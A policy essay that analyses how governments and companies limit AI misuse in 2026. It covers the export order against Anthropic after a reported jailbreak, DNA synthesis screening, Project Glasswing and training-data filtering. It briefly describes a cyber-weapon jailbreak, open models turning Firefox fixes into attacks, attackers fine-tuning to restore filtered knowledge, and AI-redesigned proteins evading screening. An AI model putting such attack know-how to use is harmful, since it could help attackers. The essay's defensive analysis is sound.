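The June 2026 order is the hardest case because people could read it as any of the three kinds of selective enforcement. Anthropic was easy to reach, officials described the danger as grave, and the administration was already in a bitter dispute with the company.

Critics object to both the choice of target and the method. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. When the order came, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

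The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The department did not publish this one, and outsiders could not read it until Bloomberg obtained it four days later.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis doubtful. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Export law also applies to the "release" of a technology, but someone who asks a hosted model a question never sees its weights or code. In 2016 the department had said that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as a release.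 In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic showed officials a jailbreak that could help make a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. If this is accurate, Anthropic knew that officials wanted it to act, although it had no warning of the letter.

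*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) traces the competing accounts to a disagreement about when officials should control a model. One theory is that they should do so only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic relied on this theory when it pointed to GPT-5.5. The other is that a dangerous ability justifies control whether or not other models have it. Its supporters argue that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late.

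Anthropic's theory is more convincing for the jailbreak itself. Anthropic's later tests found the same ability in other models, and withholding an ability that adversaries can get for free does little good. Doubt about how far the jailbreak went could still justify a short pause. But under the theory that any dangerous ability justifies control, officials would also have had to act against GPT-5.5, and they did not.

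No one has proven that officials were punishing a company they disliked. The jailbreak report covered only Fable 5, which is an innocent reason for starting with Anthropic. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. But OpenAI received its request before launch, while Anthropic lost two products that customers were already using. Hegseth's remarks are not reliable evidence of the Commerce Department's reasons, but they made it much harder to believe that the department was neutral.

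A published standard would have helped most here. Hoefer notes that CAISI, the department's testing centre, already evaluates models before release. The government has no public statement of which test results lead to which restrictions. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found it unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic, which lost its models, therefore accepted the power in principle and objected to how officials used it. That fits Tyler's finding that people can accept losing if they trust the procedure.

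Anthropic obeyed within hours, so any loss of legitimacy would more likely reduce voluntary cooperation than compliance with orders. The Amazon researchers' report led to a worldwide shutdown at Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor. The next company to find such a fault in a partner's model may hesitate to tell the government. That hesitation could seriously weaken a regulator that depends on voluntary testing and early warnings.

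When Lutnick eased the order, the Commerce Department restored access for certain trusted partners first. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, worries more about the role AI developers play in deciding who gets access. Access rules require developers to monitor their customers, judge their intentions and turn some away, although the developers' commercial interests may differ from the public's. A customer whom Anthropic or OpenAI rejects has less chance of a hearing than a company that can sue the government.

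### Whether limits on Chinese models would protect American firms

In July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, many people suspected a commercial motive. MacCarthy says some officials had suggested the limits as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, which is closer to a trade dispute than a safety measure. Suspicion fell on Anthropic because it was the only leading American developer that declined to sign the open letter against restrictions. Axios described the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on.

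The simple version of the charge does not fit what the companies did. OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models and would gain customers from a ban, yet both signed the letter. Anthropic did not sign it but did not call for a ban either, and Amodei described the less capable open models as "a public good". The charge is stronger against Anthropic's support for tighter chip controls.

Officials' motives are hard to prove, and the content of a rule is better evidence of its purpose. A rule against dangerous abilities should apply to any model that has them. If officials banned a Chinese model but left an equally capable American one available for download, a criminal could switch to the American model. The ban would do nothing for safety, and American developers would gain the Chinese company's customers.

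Some worries do depend on who made a model. The House committee chairs were concerned about reliance on Chinese suppliers, and the limits they proposed for federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure are a reasonable response. The same restriction is much harder to justify for a company like Airbnb, whose customer service is not a matter of national security.

MacCarthy proposes that all models sold in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, be required to meet American safety requirements. This could still favour American companies if officials wrote requirements that only those companies could meet. But a neutral version seems possible, since British and American officials managed to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the date set for publishing its weights. If they had found it too dangerous under a standard that also applied to Meta, Moonshot's American customers would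 have had much less reason to call the result protectionism.

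## Which fallback strategies have held up, and what they look like for AI

A fair standard for new releases would not affect models that people have already downloaded, so a government needs a fallback strategy for those. Officials and companies tried several in the older cases, and most have a workable form for AI.

### Controlling what a copy still needs

When a banned file can be freely copied, regulators can still try to control the other things it needs to do harm. Closing two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients reduced harm for about eighteen months, and blocking websites in Britain reduced piracy once the blocks covered dozens of sites at a time. An AI model depends on websites to host it and on chips to supply the computing power to run it.

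Model hosts are easy to reach but can do the least, because users soon repost banned files elsewhere, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people.

Cloud companies are better placed, because few people can run the largest models at home. But when Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, none of the companies running the model stepped in. Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. A defender testing a browser sends the same requests as an attacker, so a cloud company can't easily tell them apart from the requests alone and would have to check who the customer is.

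Chip controls work only for some purposes. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates rules about the most advanced models from rules about a fixed level of ability. She thinks export controls can limit how many parties assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, but can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. Helping an amateur make a pathogen requires a fixed level of ability, so chip controls can only delay it.

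### Screening orders for DNA

Biology has a better chokepoint, because a person with instructions for making a dangerous virus still needs physical material. Laboratories have long bought synthetic DNA by sending a sequence online to a company that makes it.

Screening adds two checks before the company ships an order. Software compares the ordered sequence with DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, known as sequences of concern. The company also verifies that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the material. If the software flags an order, staff ask questions and refuse or report the order if the answers don't satisfy them. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, also recommends that everyone involved record transfers of flagged material. These checks apply whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

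American suppliers used to do this voluntarily. A 2024 federal framework called for them to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and they mostly vouched for their own compliance. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy. The details below come from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

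| Question | Policy of 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient |
| What must they do? | Buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, only from suppliers on a government list |
| What must a listed supplier do? | Screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
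| Who checks the screening software? | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also run mock attacks on it |
| What is the penalty? | Loss of funding, and up to five years without any federal funding |
| When does it apply? | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, much as New York wants 3D printers to block gun parts. The check should work better on synthesisers because far fewer people own one and the machine compares each job with a list of known dangers.

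The policy leaves large gaps. As of early December 2026 the buying rule had not taken effect, and it will never apply to private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for tighter controls, notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage, reports other objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order among several suppliers, each of which would see only part of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rule on machines applies only to new ones, that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the policy applies only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money for its new work in time.

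Tests of the software are more encouraging. AI can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original, which might defeat a program that looks for matches. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four screening programs on fragments of sequences that AI had redesigned this way. Two reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and updated versions of the other two did better than the originals. This partly answers Esvelt's concern, but it does not help if a supplier never runs the software.

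Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what success would look like by 2030. They work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects to prevent pandemics, and they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen and each of them catches nine dangerous orders in ten. Someone who picks a supplier at random then has a chance of being caught of

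0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

on the first attempt. No earlier regime came near that figure. The RIAA sued about one file sharer in 571 in more than five years. The person also can't simply try the next supplier, because under the new policy flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. But the sum assumes a random choice. If would-be attackers could find out which suppliers do not screen, they would go straight to those, which is why Monrad and colleagues want to keep that information obscure.

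Screening has industry support that the encryption controls lacked. Netscape and Microsoft lobbied against the rules that bound them, whereas major American makers of synthetic DNA have endorsed a law covering the whole market, because they compete with firms that skip the checks. In June 2026 researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for such a law in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and both houses of Congress have bipartisan bills. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

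### Punishing harmful use

Britain's ban on legal highs punished sellers but left possession legal outside prisons, and use still fell by two-fifths. American police made hundreds of thousands of cannabis arrests a year, mostly for possession, and about half the states have since legalised the drug.

The United States has also faced this choice over information. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which applies only to people who knowingly help a crime through their instructions.

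The equivalent law for AI would punish fraud, break-ins and the sharing of fake sexual images, but not having a model or removing its refusals. It could also punish anyone who supplies an adapted model to a person they know is planning a crime. The Take It Down Act already works roughly like this, since it punishes publishing a fake image rather than owning the generator. The police would not need to find out who downloaded what, because victims come to them. This approach should also damage a rule's legitimacy less than punishing people for altering models at home.

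The main objection to punishment is that it comes after the harm and works only if offenders can be caught and care about being caught. A ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members has almost no chance of being punished, and someone willing to start an epidemic may not care about prison. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) counts punishment as a way of preventing harmful use, but only where the threat is credible.

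Giving up possession offences also has a drawback, because police could no longer charge someone who has shared nothing. Keeping the offence for child abuse images seems justified, since the images are themselves harmful, while a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. For most other dangers, prosecutors could make more use of evidence of preparation. A flagged DNA order, for example, gives police a suspect before anybody gets hurt.

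### Offering a lawful alternative

Streaming brought paying customers back to music, and cheap licensed shops absorbed most of Colorado's illegal cannabis trade. The Clipper chip probably failed because buyers wanted encryption that the police could not undo.

For ordinary users of AI, the alternative is a closed model whose developer watches for misuse, but it costs more. On hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.28. Spotify won because an extra song cost nothing, but a closed model at these prices has to be clearly better, and for much everyday work it isn't.

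Security workers need different treatment because safeguards against attackers can also block their work, as Hugging Face found when its systems were broken into. Anthropic runs a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against hacking, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

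Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this arrangement. Baptista and Chen report that the company argued advanced defensive tools should also be available to open-source developers and small security teams. Z.ai gains from saying so, but it has a point about small teams. If a registration scheme keeps a three-person security team waiting for months, the team will turn to a downloadable model, much as New York's slow licensing of cannabis shops sent people elsewhere.

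The bigger limitation is that a lawful alternative attracts only people who would be content with it, not those who want a model for extortion. But it can keep the law-abiding majority with companies that monitor use, which leaves investigators a smaller group to search.

### Using the preparation time

Making society harder to hurt played little part in the older regimes. The closest example is Portugal, where more treatment for drug users probably reduced deaths more than the change in the law did. For AI, this approach has become the main alternative to restricting access.

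Toner's argument starts from cost. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching an existing level of ability gets cheaper very quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule meant to keep a fixed ability scarce therefore has to cover more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

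Toner proposes accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and using the time before they do, an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen defences. Modest restrictions still help because they lengthen this buffer, and testing helps by showing early which abilities are coming.

Bernardi and colleagues sort measures by when they take effect, using the example of a criminal who sends a company's staff convincing fake emails. The company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend against it by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also plan a remedy, for instance by planting false documents so that whatever the criminal steals and sells is worth less.

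Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion from the history of computer security. Companies fought internet worms by paying people who reported flaws, building safer browsers and delivering fixes faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Free automated tools surpassed human experts at finding flaws years ago, and they helped defenders more than attackers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because most of those tools need a skilled person to turn the flaws into attacks, while GLM-5.3 can do that by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to knock major websites offline.

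Governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, schools, hospitals and power companies, while restricting an AI company takes one order, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed.

### Project Glasswing and the five months after it

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of using preparation time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its closed model Mythos Preview so that they could fix important software first.

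| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's partners get Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixes 423 security bugs in Firefox, against about 420 in the previous 14 months |
| 22 May | Partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Maintainers of open-source software have fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws reported to them |
| Early June | Maintainers have fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds |
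| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays the weights by two weeks |
| Late August | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 |
| September | Maintainers have fixed 202 flaws, and 2,096 more are waiting |
| 17 September to 26 October | GLM-5.3 breaks into all six Firefox versions released in this period, in Epoch's tests |

The Firefox figures come from CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, the May figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the June figures from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the September figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws.

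Defenders had a little under five months between the closed model and the downloadable one. Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up depends on the test. On Epoch AI's general index of hacking ability, it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos. But on one test of building attacks, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The attack-building result is more relevant to anyone who runs a vulnerable system.

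Organisations that could fix their own code used the time well. Besides Mozilla, companies using a public Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software did far worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and by September it had counted 26,153 suspected flaws and told the maintainers about roughly a tenth of them. Between early June and September maintainers fixed 105, or about 35 a month. At that rate, the 2,096 still waiting would take

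2,096 / 35 ≈ 60 months,

or five years.

The hard part was now dealing with flaws once they were found. People have to confirm each one, write a report, design a repair and release it, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Several maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer whose textbook once tested the export rules, objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had reasonable answers in May. Details would help attackers, most reports were still inside the usual 90 days before publication, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. By September the 90-day period explained much less, although unannounced fixes may still make the count of patched flaws too low.

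### When the fix itself helps the attacker

Repairing software has a further problem, because a published fix tells attackers where the flaw was. How long a user stays exposed depends on two delays:

days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days an attacker needs to build the attack.

The WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. A hospital that installed updates every 30 days would have been safe. If an attacker needs only two days, that hospital is exposed for 28 days each time. Attacks usually used to take longer. Anthropic's security researchers cite an analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. In the researchers' own tests, the AI model Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks without help.

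Epoch's Firefox experiment showed that a downloadable model could now turn a public security fix into a working attack too, within two days. The malicious web page could read files on a visitor's computer and steal saved passwords. Installing updates promptly would not have helped, because the attack was ready before the update arrived. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, which may not be fast enough. Secrecy is also awkward for open-source projects, where outsiders expect to see every change, and AI models are getting better at working out what a fix changed from the finished program.

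Preparation has gone worse in biology. Toner wrote in 2025 that society had already entered the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens. American DNA screening will not take full effect until October 2027, about two and a half years later, but the measured lag for open-weight models is about half a year. Toner listed other measures, including stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital readiness, which also help against natural epidemics. Nearly all of these measures take longer than six months. Toner concedes that the strategy could fail if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together.

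### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned a dangerous capability. The nearest precedent is the crush-resistant OxyContin pill, which was harder to abuse but led many users to switch to heroin.

The main evidence for AI comes from *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some of the models, they used automatic filters to remove text about biological threats from the training data. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than safeguards that developers add after training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing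 power for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. A filtered model with a search tool could find the missing material and work with it, because filtering removes knowledge but leaves the ability to reason. A larger model may also work out some of the missing material itself, and the models in these experiments had less than a hundredth of the parameters of GLM-5.2.

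Moonshot tried filtering in October 2026, removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the scores on a hacking test.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 per cent |

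Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Based on early results, Ament and colleagues thought the filtered model might even be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of attack they had tested.

Biology and hacking probably differ because making a pathogen depends on specialised facts in a limited set of documents, while breaking into software depends mostly on understanding code. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data without making a model worse at programming, but it can't leave out code if people buy the model to write software.

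The other objection is that people can switch to an unfiltered model. Two months before Moonshot filtered its model, Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and anyone who wants a hacking model can download it. Filtering protects the public from a given ability only if every developer near the frontier filters before any of them releases a model with that ability. It is already too late to do this for hacking. It may not be too late for biology, though nobody outside the companies can be sure what biological knowledge the latest open-weight models contain.

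### Verdicts

| Strategy | Verdict | Conditions under which it held |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling what a copy needs | Held for a time | The need was physical or hard to replace, and the controls covered most suppliers at once. DNA screening could meet both conditions, but the 2026 policy leaves out private buyers |
| Punishing harmful use | Held for ordinary crime, failed against offenders abroad | The harm left a victim and evidence, and police could reach the offender. It is no protection against a single catastrophic act |
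| Offering a lawful alternative | Held | The lawful version met the same demand and was about as cheap and convenient. It failed when people wanted the very thing it left out |
| Using the preparation time | Held for a time, in part | One organisation could find the flaw, fix it and deliver the fix within weeks. It has failed so far for much open-source software, and in biology it has barely started |
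| Leaving material out of training | Held in small tests on biology, failed for hacking | The danger depended on specialised knowledge, and the attacker could not supply that knowledge in the prompt or switch to an unfiltered model |
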